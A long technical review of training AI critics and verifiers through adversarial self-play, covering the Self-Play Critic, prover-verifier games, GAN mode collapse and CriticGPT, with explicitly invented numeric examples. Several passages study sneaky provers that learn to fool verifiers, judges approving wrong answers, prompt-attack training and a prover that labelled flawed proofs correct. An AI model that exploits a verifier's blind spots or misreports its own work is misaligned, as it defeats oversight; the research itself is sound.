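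Shao and colleagues have strong evidence that the whole system works. Their final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, with its proofs graded by mathematical experts. The best human score was 90. The team also had to train the proof-writing model to assess its own work, because it initially tended to label its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws.

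### The Self-Play Critic's rule

The Self-Play Critic's validity check counts a rewritten step as wrong if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewrite. Chen and colleagues preferred this to asking a language model to judge the step, which they thought would be biased. They don't give a value for N, the number of completions per step. The 16 attempts they report for harder problems are whole solutions rather than completions from a step.

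Suppose the solver tries to complete the solution eight times from each step, and the original step has passed its half of the test. If the rewrite is sound but so unusual that the solver succeeds from it only 20% of the time, there is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that all eight attempts fail and the sound step is labelled wrong. If the rewrite contains a real error that the solver notices and repairs 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one attempt succeeds and the real error is discarded.

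Changing the number of completions makes one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common.

| Completions from the rewrite | Sound step (20% success) labelled wrong | Real error (10% success) dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 34% |
| 8 | 17% | 57% |
| 16 | 3% | 81% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 97% |

The critic therefore sees errors that are fatal to a particular solver, but the rule drops many that the solver can repair, such as a slip that the next line of working would expose. A stronger solver repairs more errors, so an error kept with one solver may be dropped with another. This could partly explain why the critic's recall fell on DeltaBench's long, self-correcting solutions.

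Because the solver must succeed in at least six of eight attempts from the original step, the contest probably contains few errors in opening steps, where a solver chooses its approach, and many in the routine work that follows. Most of the training data comes from problems that the solver got right in no more than half of its first attempts. If the solver has a 50% chance of success from an opening step, that step has only a 14% chance of meeting the requirement. A later step from which the solver succeeds 90% of the time has a 96% chance.

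A false label reverses the rewards. When a sound rewrite is labelled an error, a critic that correctly accepts it earns −1 and the generator earns +1. The generator can then earn rewards by writing odd but sound steps that confuse the solver, and the critic learns to reject them. Still, the labels were good enough for the critic to improve on human-labelled tests, at least over two short rounds.

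### Why a lopsided contest teaches little

The second round made the critic worse at first because the two models were unevenly matched. The round 1 generator fooled the round 1 critic with only 13.2% of its real errors. Chen and colleagues added the data from these games to the round 1 data, and the critic trained on both scored 72.0 on ProcessBench, down from 76.8. They then matched the same generator with the initial critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and the score rose to 77.7.

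An even contest helps because a win-or-lose reward varies most when both sides are equally likely to win. If a player wins with probability p and earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, its average reward is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and is only about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

This quantity also sets the size of the learning signal. Reinforcement learning compares each result with the average, so a win counts as 1 − p and a loss as −p. A player that wins 99% of the time learns almost nothing from another win, which counts as only 0.01. It would learn much more from a loss, but losses are rare. For the simplest player, which makes a single choice and wins with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the derivative of the average reward with respect to the weight θ is exactly p(1 − p).

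The Self-Play Critic, for example, needs both a right and a wrong critique of the same error to form a training pair. The fourth column below gives the chance that its four attempts include both, assuming the critic has the same chance of missing each error and the attempts are independent.

| Generator against critic | Generator's wins | p(1 − p) | Errors that give a useful pair | ProcessBench score after training |
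|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial against initial | 20.6% | 0.16 | 60% | 76.8 |
| Round 1 against round 1 | 13.2% | 0.11 | 43% | 72.0 |
| Round 1 against initial | 32.5% | 0.22 | 78% | 77.7 |

Some errors are much harder to catch than others, so the true shares are probably lower. If the critic always missed 13.2% of the errors and always caught the rest, the average win rate would be the same, but no error would give a useful pair.

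However, evenness cannot be the whole explanation. The first round was fairly lopsided and still produced most of the improvement, presumably because the critic had more left to learn. A weak signal should also slow learning, not undo it. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting. Half of the critic's training samples are wrong verdicts, so if the critic rarely errs, those samples must come from a small and perhaps unusual set of errors.

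False labels could make this worse. Suppose that 10 of every 100 rewrites that pass the validity check are actually sound, and that the critic accepts 8 of them, each of which counts as a win for the generator. If the generator wins 32.5% of the time, about a quarter of its wins are false. If it wins 13.2% of the time, more than half are. As the critic improves, label errors make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes, and training on them would make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many of their labels were false, so this remains a guess.

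The two versions of round 2 also differed in which model wrote the critiques. In the successful version, the initial critic wrote all the critiques in the data and was then trained on them. In the failed one, the round 1 critic wrote the new critiques. Chen and colleagues report only one score for each version. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of opponent matters, but it does not isolate the win rate as the cause.

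*RLAC* gives separate evidence that a contest can become uneven when only one player learns. When the researchers froze the critic in the programming task, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. The share stayed above 39% when the critic kept learning. In the biography task, the generator facing a frozen critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right (82.5% instead of 81.7%) by saying less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning.

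### The relative size of the two models

Kirchner and colleagues found that training worked better when the verifier was much smaller than the prover than when the two were equal in size. They kept the prover the same and varied the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used in pretraining. Training went much the same way with verifiers from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust from round to round, and the prover wrote accurate solutions that were hard to follow.

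A verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size also failed. In the problem about Shawna's father, who is 45, the prover's solution repeatedly said it would define some useful concepts, then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues think that a verifier this small may be unable to check the work at all. They suggest that the equal-sized verifier failed because a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They also warn that poor settings might explain both failures, since they had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one size of verifier.

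The Self-Play Critic appears to be a counterexample, since its generator and critic were the same size and the critic improved in both rounds. The results may not conflict, because Kirchner and colleagues measured how long a prover needed to find a weakness in the verifier, while Chen and colleagues measured how well the critic judged natural errors. Chen and colleagues did not train a new generator to exploit the final critic, which might have been easy to fool.

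The players in the Self-Play Critic were also equal only in size. The generator was weak, since most of its rewrites did not introduce real errors. It trained on a few thousand stored games per round, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' provers kept training against a fixed verifier until their wrong solutions scored as well as right ones or they reached a set number of steps. The generator therefore had little of the practice it needed to predict the critic's mistakes. The Self-Play Critic also writes an analysis before its verdict, while Kirchner and colleagues' verifier only gives a score. Writing out a check may make a critic's mistakes less predictable, though neither team tested this.

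Results from other systems suggest that training can work when the generator and critic are the same size. In GAR, the discriminator was smaller than the reasoner in the experiments with Qwen models, but the two were the same size in those with Llama models because no smaller Llama reasoning model was available. The reasoner's score on the 2024 AIME rose in both cases, by 7.3 points with Qwen and 10.0 with Llama. However, these reasoners were trained to give correct answers, so they put less pressure on the critic than a sneaky prover does. On present evidence, the win rate is a better guide than model size to whether the contest is even, and researchers can measure it during training.

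### When one player collapses

An uneven contest can end with one player giving the same response to everything. Pan and colleagues saw this when they combined voting with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work. The verifier began to reject almost every solution, so its recall rose to nearly 100% on wrong solutions and fell to nearly zero on correct ones. The model then revised answers that had been right, and its final accuracy dropped from about 45% to almost nothing. Its first attempts soon collapsed too.

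Pan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training data. Solutions that reach the most common answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, so the verifier learned many signs of a wrong solution and few of a correct one. CoVerRL avoids the collapse by training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. A verifier that rejects everything is right 80% of the time if 80% of its examples are wrong, but only half the time if the numbers are equal. CoVerRL also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the version that failed, so the balance may not be the only reason it avoids the collapse.

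Singh and colleagues describe two other kinds of collapse in training V1. In one, which they call the safe bet, the verifier gives every program a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reward is 1 minus the distance between the score and the truth, this always yields a reward of 0.5. A verifier that cannot yet tell good programs from bad ones would average no more than that by guessing, and would sometimes get nothing. V1 therefore gives a reward only when the score is within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then gets no reward, so even guessing does better.

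The other collapse affects the generator. If the verifier is rewarded for scoring two wrong programs near 0, its task is easiest when both programs are empty. One model plays both roles and learns from the sum of their rewards, so it can increase its verifier reward by generating empty programs. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct program.

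Two separate models with opposing rewards have less incentive to help each other in this way, but another problem arises when the two sides are easy to tell apart. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to predict whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written a solution, and by the end of the first round it could do so almost perfectly. Because most helpful solutions were right and most sneaky ones wrong, the verifier could score well by recognising the writer's style, even with perfectly correct labels. In the final round, the small model did little better than chance when the reward put convincingness first, but the provers stayed easy to distinguish throughout when it put correctness first.

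## How a critic comes to fit one generator's errors

Self-play can produce a critic that overfits to its generator even when the labels are correct and the players are evenly matched. How much worse the critic can do on natural errors than on the generator's errors depends on how much the two kinds differ.

### Two averages and the distance between them

Let e stand for an error in its context, meaning a wrong step together with the problem and the steps before it. Let m(e) be the probability that the critic misses it. If a source produces each error with probability P(e), the critic's miss rate on that source is an average:

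M(P) = Σ P(e) m(e)

The sum runs over all possible errors, and the critic's recall is 1 − M(P). Write N for the distribution of natural errors and G for the generator's. The same critic faces both, so m(e) stays the same and only the weights differ:

M(N) − M(G) = Σ [N(e) − G(e)] m(e)

Because m(e) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is largest when the critic misses every error that is more common in N and catches all the others. It then equals the sum of N(e) − G(e) over the errors that are more common in N. That sum is the total variation distance, TV(N, G). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no error in common. The same argument works in the other direction, so

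|M(N) − M(G)| ≤ TV(N, G)

Suppose a critic misses 5% of its generator's errors. If the distance between the distributions of generated and natural errors is 0.1, the critic misses at most 15% of natural errors. At a distance of 0.9 it could miss as many as 95%, so its contest score puts almost no limit on how many natural errors it misses.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a more general bound, with an extra term for sources that label the same item differently. That term disappears if a wrong step is wrong whoever wrote it. The paper also explains that total variation is a poor measure in practice, because nobody can estimate it accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions and because it counts every difference between two sources, even those that would never affect a classifier's verdicts. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*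 (2021) calls the bound very loose because it doesn't depend on which classifiers are under consideration. The bound is even looser for written solutions, because two people rarely word a solution identically, so the total variation between their errors is close to 1 even if they make the same mistakes.

Ben-David and colleagues therefore use a distance that counts only differences that matter to the classifiers under study. Researchers can estimate such a distance by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart and measuring how often it fails. The improved bound also includes the error of the best single classifier for both sources combined. If that error is small, some critic would catch both natural errors and the generator's. Training may still settle on a different critic, because it doesn't favor one critic over another that does equally well against the generator.

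### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Natural errors and the generator's errors fall into the same three kinds, but in different proportions.

| Kind of error | Share of natural errors | Share of the generator's errors | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips in calculation | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Misreadings of the problem | 30% | 18% | 80% |
| Unjustified assumptions | 20% | 2% | 20% |

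The critic's recall is 90.8% on the generator's errors (0.80 × 95 + 0.18 × 80 + 0.02 × 20) and 75.5% on natural errors (0.50 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.20 × 20), a gap of 15.3 percentage points. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is 0.30, so the gap could have been as large as 30 points. A critic that caught every slip and no other errors would reach that limit, with a recall of 80% on the generator's errors and 50% on natural ones.

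This calculation assumes that the critic catches the same share of each kind whoever made the errors. Without that assumption, the gap has two parts:

M(N) − M(G) = Σ (n − g) × m_G + Σ n × (m_N − m_G)

For each kind of error, n is its share of natural errors and g is its share of the generator's errors. The critic's miss rate on errors of that kind is m_N for natural errors and m_G for the generator's. The first sum comes from the mix of kinds and the second from differences within a kind. For example, if the critic caught only 85% of natural slips, its recall on natural errors would fall another 5 points, to 70.5%.

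### Kinds of error that are missing or rare

Some kinds of error never appear in a contest. The underlying model may be too weak to write them, as Juneja and colleagues suspect of misapplied theorems. The generator's instructions may not mention them, or the validity check may throw them out because the solver usually repairs them. The critic's recall then looks high on every kind of error in the contest, and sorting its mistakes by kind doesn't reveal the missing ones. If a missing kind makes up 20% of natural errors, it can add up to 20 percentage points to the critic's miss rate on natural errors.

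A kind of error can also be present but too rare to influence training. In the invented example, raising recall on unjustified assumptions from 20% to 80% would catch an additional 12% of all natural errors, but only an additional 1.2% of the generator's. Raising recall on slips from 95% to 97% would catch an additional 1% of natural errors and 1.6% of the generator's. The critic therefore earns more reward for the small improvement on slips than for the large one on assumptions. Researchers can discover this imbalance more easily than a missing kind of error, because the contest results would show the critic's low recall on assumptions if they reported each kind separately.

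### Signs that someone altered the passage

A critic can also win by recognising who wrote a step. The validity check removes the generator's correct steps before they reach the Self-Play Critic, so, apart from labelling mistakes, every generator step it sees is wrong and every correct step comes from a solver. A critic that recognised the generator's phrasing could get nearly every verdict right without checking any mathematics. The reward did not require the Self-Play Critic to learn more than this, but its gains on natural errors show that it did.

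Errors made on purpose often show signs of being deliberate. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, prompted language models to insert realistic errors, but the models often announced that they were making a mistake or wrote errors that looked implausible.

In the prover–verifier game, the helpful and sneaky provers stayed easy to tell apart under CGC, the reward that puts correctness first. Kirchner and colleagues observed that the sneaky prover's answers quickly became wrong under CGC, while their convincingness rose more slowly than under SRC. If the helpful prover is right 90% of the time and the sneaky one is wrong 95% of the time, a verifier that only tells their styles apart would label more than 90% of their solutions correctly, but this would not help it judge solutions by anyone else.

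Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions written after such a split do little to make the verifier more robust. Under CGC, the sneaky prover needed fewer training steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers did not test what the verifier had learned. Its training data also included the base prover's solutions, and recognising the two roles would not have helped it with those.

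Research on images shows that such signs can be reliable even when people do not notice them. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) trained new classifiers on faces from 15 finished generators. These classifiers recognised 99.3% of the faces made by other generators of the same design that had started from different random weights. The discriminators had therefore left similar flaws in all of them. If the same is true of text, a critic that relies on surface signs could do well against a new generator of the same design, and researchers might mistake this for a general ability to find errors.

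### Errors that fit their context differently

An inserted error can be identical to a natural one and still be easier to catch, because the surrounding work is different. In the notebook problem, the generator's rewrite applied the 25% discount only to the notebooks beyond ten, but step 1 had already priced all twelve together. A solver that had actually misread the discount would probably have priced the first ten and the last two separately. A critic could learn to detect this mismatch between a step and the work before it, and would then miss the natural error, where the earlier steps lead to the mistake.

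Generated errors can also occur in different places from natural ones. The Self-Play Critic's generator rewrites correct steps from which a solver usually reaches the right answer. Natural errors are more likely where the solver struggles. A critic that began as a model similar to the solver may struggle at the same points, so the errors it most needs to catch could be the hardest for it to judge.

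In another invented example, every error is a mistake in carrying a digit. The critic catches 90% of these errors in short sums and 40% in long ones. The generator puts 80% of its errors in short sums, so the critic catches 80% of them overall. If 90% of natural carrying errors occur in long sums, the critic catches only 45% of the natural errors. Comparing the two sources by kind of error would show no difference, because both make only carrying errors.

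Wu and colleagues found such a gap in one model. It recognised 83% of inserted multiplication errors but only 20% of natural ones, even though 99% of the natural errors also appeared word for word among the inserted ones.

### Blind spots that two copies share

The generator and the critic often start as copies of one model, so they can share the same errors. Suppose the model treats every infinite series whose terms shrink to zero as having a finite sum, a rule that fails for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The model will sometimes use this rule when it solves problems, but it is unlikely to choose it when it has to write a deliberate error, because it treats the rule as true. As a critic, it accepts the rule for the same reason. The error can therefore be common in ordinary solutions but rare in self-play, and the critic doesn't detect it in either.

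The contest could still correct the belief if the generator happened to write the error and a check based on known answers identified it.

Critics with different designs may have blind spots that only partly overlap. Pathak and Dufour trained image generators to fool one classifier with the ResNet-50 design, then tested the images on other classifiers. Separately trained ResNet-50 classifiers detected only 5% of the images. Classifiers with two other designs, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3, detected 31% and 51%. All the classifiers had been at least 98% accurate on real images.

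Language models from different companies can share weaknesses too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes self-play that trains a model on the verdicts of a judge without reference answers. Over five rounds, the judge's scores stayed near 0.9, while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 44% of an eight-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before self-play and 93% after one round. After that round, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted at the start. This setting is harsher than a contest with known answers, because nothing in the training corrects the judge, but it shows that a panel of judges from different families can approve the same bad work.

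### Narrowing and mode collapse

The generator's errors can also become less varied during training, because its reward favours the type of error that the critic currently misses most often. Suppose the critic misses 5% of slips, 20% of misreadings and 80% of unjustified assumptions, as in the first invented example, and every attempt produces a real error. Under the Self-Play Critic's rewards, the generator earns an average of −0.9 for a slip, −0.6 for a misreading and +0.6 for an assumption. A mixture of the three earns a weighted average of these numbers, so the generator does best by writing only assumptions.

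The penalty for moving away from the initial policy weakens this effect. Ideal training would multiply the initial share of each kind of error by e^(r/β), where r is the average reward for that kind, and then rescale the shares to add up to 1. A large β keeps the mixture close to the original. The Self-Play Critic's β is 0.1, so the difference of 1.5 in average reward between slips and assumptions would multiply the odds of an assumption rather than a slip by e¹⁵, or about three million. Its generator trained too briefly to come close to this.

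GAN researchers call the same problem mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as images of one digit, and a collapsed generator produces only a few of them. Metz, Poole and colleagues explain how this happens in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Each update moves the generator toward that image. The discriminator then learns to reject it, the generator moves to another, and the cycle can continue forever. In a test with eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, an ordinary GAN generator moved from cluster to cluster without ever covering them all at once.

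Metz and colleagues' remedy was to simulate the discriminator's next few updates before each generator update, and to judge the generator's change by the result. This makes the generator less likely to adopt a trick that the discriminator would soon learn to spot. Ordinary training doesn't account for the discriminator's response, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) also explains. Metz and colleagues tested the remedy on images of three digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ordinary training produced an average of 31 combinations, and looking ten updates ahead raised this to 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the average rose from 628 to 817.

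A GAN has one protection against collapse that the error contest lacks. Its discriminator also sees real images. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator rates an image x as real with probability

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data(x) and p_G(x) are the probabilities of x among real and generated images. If the generator produces an image too often, D(x) falls, and if it neglects one, D(x) rises. With ideal training, the generator would end up matching the real images. In the error contest, natural errors have no such role in the rewards. Even ideal training would therefore give the generator no reason to make errors in their natural proportions.

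Collapse also matters more in the error contest than in a GAN, because the critic is the model developers want to keep. With a GAN, they normally keep the generator and throw the discriminator away, so it doesn't matter much if the discriminator has learned to recognise only the latest fakes.

*Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris, 2021) keeps the discriminator to correct a model that outlines parts of the heart in medical scans. Late in training, the discriminator sees mostly realistic outlines, so it can forget what bad ones look like, or memorise the real ones and reject everything else. The researchers therefore kept showing it deliberately corrupted outlines until training ended. A critic is in a somewhat better position, because the validity check ensures that it always has real errors to find. But once it catches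 every slip, the generator gains nothing by writing more slips, and without practice the critic may lose the ability to catch them.

Language models have shown similar problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) names "Diversity Illusion" as a key cause of collapse in self-play training for reasoning. Its remedy includes a measure of variety that accounts for the skills involved.

### What an adaptive generator can reach

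Adaptation can also make a critic's training broader than a fixed collection of errors would, because a sneaky generator gets the most reward for the kinds of errors the critic is worst at catching. In the invented example, training would reward it for writing more unjustified assumptions, which make up only 2% of its errors at first but are the critic's main weakness.

Distributionally robust optimisation puts this argument in mathematical form. As Michel (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains, it trains a model to do as well as possible on the worst distribution in a chosen set. Suppose the set contains every error distribution that the generator could learn to produce, and training reduces the critic's worst miss rate over the whole set to w. If the set includes natural errors, the critic misses at most a share w of them, whatever the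 generator was writing when training stopped. If it doesn't, the earlier bound gives

M(N) ≤ w + the smallest TV(N, Q) for any distribution Q in the set

This is a much better guarantee than one that depends on the generator's latest errors. The equilibrium argument for self-play in Go is similar. But the guarantee holds only if the generator finds the critic's worst case, so a low miss rate against a weak generator does not establish w. The choice of set matters just as much, and Michel calls careful design of the set critical to the method's success.

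*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training an attacker to write prompts that provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o sorted samples of the attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained alone had settled on one dominant tactic, while an attacker whose opponent trained alongside it still used a balanced range. This suggests that a critic that keeps learning can prevent some of the narrowing, because each trick stops working once the critic has learned it. But the experiment concerned harmful prompts, and a varied set of attacks need not resemble natural errors.

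*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar theoretical result for a generator that responds to a verifier's decisions. When the verifier wrongly rejects a step, the generator may continue in a way it never would have with an expert verifier, and may make an error that is almost absent from records of the expert's sessions. The paper constructs a case in which a verifier trained on such records accepts many more wrong steps than one trained on the consequences of its own decisions. The increase is proportional to the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of possible verifiers is.

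The generator's ability to write real errors limits this argument. Its chance of winning with a given kind of error is the chance that its attempt passes the validity check times the chance that the critic then misses the error. The following numbers are again invented.

| Kind of error | Attempts that pass the check | Real errors that the critic misses | Attempts that win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
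| Misreadings | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Unjustified assumptions | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The generator will favour misreadings, even though the critic is much worse at catching assumptions. If the critic then learns to catch 95% of misreadings, they win only 3% of the time and assumptions become the best choice. Given enough training, adaptation can therefore correct a poor mix of errors. It cannot help if the generator never writes a real error of the missing kind, because there is no success to reward. A similar problem arises when the generator and critic share a false belief that the generator is very unlikely to write down as an error. A generator that only rewrites a solver's correct steps also cannot reproduce the situations in which that solver goes wrong by itself.

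Adaptation should also remove some surface signs, since the generator loses whenever the critic uses them to identify its output, but other signs may replace them. Pathak and Dufour ran five rounds in which new generators learned to fool classifiers from all earlier rounds. Each time, the new generators succeeded, but new classifiers found new flaws, and generators trained separately in the same round had largely the same flaws.

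An adaptive generator broadens the critic's knowledge only if the critic also keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. The classifiers from the last round detected 86% of the images from their own round but less than 1% of those from the first. Each had started from random weights and seen only its own round's images, so it had never needed to learn the earlier flaws.

Finally, the generator is not trained to write errors that its reward does not favour, even if they are common in real work. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025), the model that writes sneaky errors is rewarded partly for whether its answer is wrong, correctly formatted and a suitable length, but an answer can meet all three criteria with a mistake that nobody would make. The choice of reward also affects which attacks the critic learns to resist. Kirchner and colleagues trained some verifiers against provers that were rewarded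 only with the verifier's score and had no helpful or sneaky role. These verifiers generally became more resistant to such provers, but only sometimes to provers with the SRC or CGC reward.

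## Critics trained on errors inserted by people or scripts

A critic that competes against a generator may do badly on natural errors because the generator adapted to it or because the critic was trained on artificial errors. Three studies help separate these causes because none of them trained a model to write the errors. Two used scripts to insert the errors, and the third paid programmers to do it. All three then tested on natural errors.

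Some errors fall between inserted and natural. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting hallucinations, describes a semi-natural category, in which a model makes genuine errors under conditions researchers arrange, such as having to answer a question without the document it needs.

### A bug detector that learned from random edits

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, studied small bugs in Python programs, including variable misuse, in which a programmer writes one variable where another belongs, such as width × width instead of width × height. Their detector started from CuBERT, a language model with 340 million parameters already trained on a large amount of source code. They trained it further on equal numbers of correct functions and functions in which a script had replaced one variable at random, then ran three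 tests.

| Buggy functions | Correct functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 336 with inserted bugs | 336 | Close to perfect |
| 336 with real bugs | 336 | Precision down 7%, recall down 56% |
| 336 with real bugs | 61,539 | Precision of 3% |

The team found the real bugs by searching the history of GitHub projects for changes that fixed a misused variable. They kept only fixes that matched the script's rules for making bugs, so the inserted and real bugs were the same kind of edit. The detector must therefore have struggled with which variables programmers confuse and where. A random replacement often puts a variable where it makes little sense, whereas a programmer is more likely to confuse two variables that could both make sense there.

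The small drop in precision in the second test could have happened without more false alarms. If the detector flags 5% of correct functions in both tests, a recall of 95% gives a precision of 95% on a balanced test. A recall of 39% still gives a precision of 89%, because the test has so few correct functions to flag by mistake. Precision on a balanced test can therefore be high even when the detector misses most of the bugs.

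### Base rates and false alarms

The third test changed only the amount of correct code. This can't affect recall, because the bugs are the same, but it has a large effect on precision. If there are k correct programs for every buggy one, and a detector has recall r and flags a share f of the correct programs, then

precision = r / (r + k × f)

He and colleagues cite an estimate that, for bugs of this kind, correct programs outnumber buggy ones by about 2,000 to 1. Their own test had about 183 correct functions per bug. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical detector with 90% recall that flags 5% of correct programs.

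| Correct programs per buggy one | False alarms for each bug in the code | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 183 | 9 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.9% |

With 2,000 correct programs for every buggy one, a reader would have to check more than a hundred alarms to find one bug. For half its alarms to be real at the same recall, the detector could flag only about one in 2,200 correct programs.

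The real detectors had a similar false alarm rate but much lower recall. In the third test, one trained only on inserted bugs had 35.4% recall and 3.4% precision. It therefore caught 119 of the 336 bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms, or 5.4% of the correct functions. With 2,000 correct functions for each buggy one, its precision would be about 0.3%.

Precision falls mostly because bugs are rare, and it could fall even if the training bugs were perfectly realistic. Recall falls because inserted bugs differ from real ones. A further experiment on wrong operators, such as < in place of <=, supports this explanation for recall. The team gave detectors a second round of training with realistic proportions of correct code. Recall on real bugs was 44% when the few bugs in that round were real and 6% when they were inserted.

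These detectors were small by current standards, and they handled bugs that can be fixed by changing a word or two. The labels were also imperfect, because a function counted as correct if the search had found no fix for it, and some of these functions probably contained unnoticed bugs. But graph neural networks, which have a different design from CuBERT, had a similar drop in performance. This included one trained on bugs from BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to insert.

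### CriticGPT and the bugs that contractors hid

Contractors can choose bugs more carefully than a script that edits at random. To make training data for CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, then tested whether an existing critic caught it. The critic was supposed to miss the bug at least once in three attempts, but OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule. The rule is also fairly lenient, because a critic that catches a bug 80% of the time has a 49% chance of missing it at least once in three independent attempts.

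The team twice replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one during the work, so many of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT. The contractors were doing by hand much of what a sneaky generator does, which made their bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to spot.

The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. In most of the tests, CriticGPT also sampled 28 critiques and chose among them by the reward model's score, with a bonus for covering more passages of the code.

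For natural errors, the researchers used ChatGPT answers that a person had rated poorly while pointing out a clear problem. On these answers, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 62.8% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. So training on inserted bugs produced a critic that was useful on natural ones. However, the ratings also reflected accuracy, concision and nitpicking, so they don't measure recall. The natural bugs were also easier to find than the inserted ones, since a person had already noticed each one, and they were less severe on average.

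The researchers also used CriticGPT to look for errors that people had missed. They ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When second raters judged "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group and its critiques may have swayed the contractors. But CriticGPT found real problems that the first raters had overlooked, in a domain far from its training.

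The inserted bugs seem to have helped mainly by making the labels more reliable. Critics trained only on comparisons from unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4. A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows what a good critique should mention. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to, which produced a worse reward model.

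CriticGPT also shows signs of overfitting to the inserted bugs. The version without search did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers attribute this partly to greater caution, which improved precision but reduced recall, and partly to ChatGPT's longer training. A version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training to CriticGPT had lower precision and recall on natural bugs. The training therefore helped overall, even though it taught the critic to neglect some kinds of error.

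CriticGPT does not seem to have relied much on signs of tampering. The team trained separate classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the task was difficult for small classifiers. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

The least encouraging result on natural errors came from competitive programming. Contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a hard problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running code. Critiques from an early critic, which worked without the search, did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution.

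### Scripts that copied a model's own mistakes

If unrealistic errors are the only problem, a script that reproduces natural errors exactly should solve it. Wu and colleagues came close to testing this. They wanted to teach small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes while multiplying four-digit numbers or solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

They first trained models on correct solutions and studied the models' mistakes. For multiplication, they then wrote scripts that produced similar mistakes. Half of the errors in addition steps were carrying mistakes, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 instead of 96,252. The rest changed one or two digits or added a random amount. The scripts put one to four errors at random places in a fifth of the training solutions, and followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned by imitation to write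 the admission and the correction, but not the error.

To check how realistic the scripted errors were, the researchers took 100 natural multiplication errors from each of three models and had the script generate 10,000 errors for the step where each one occurred. The script exactly reproduced 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors at least once, 96.0% of Llama-3.2's and 99.0% of gemma-3's. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, the script had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error in a single attempt.

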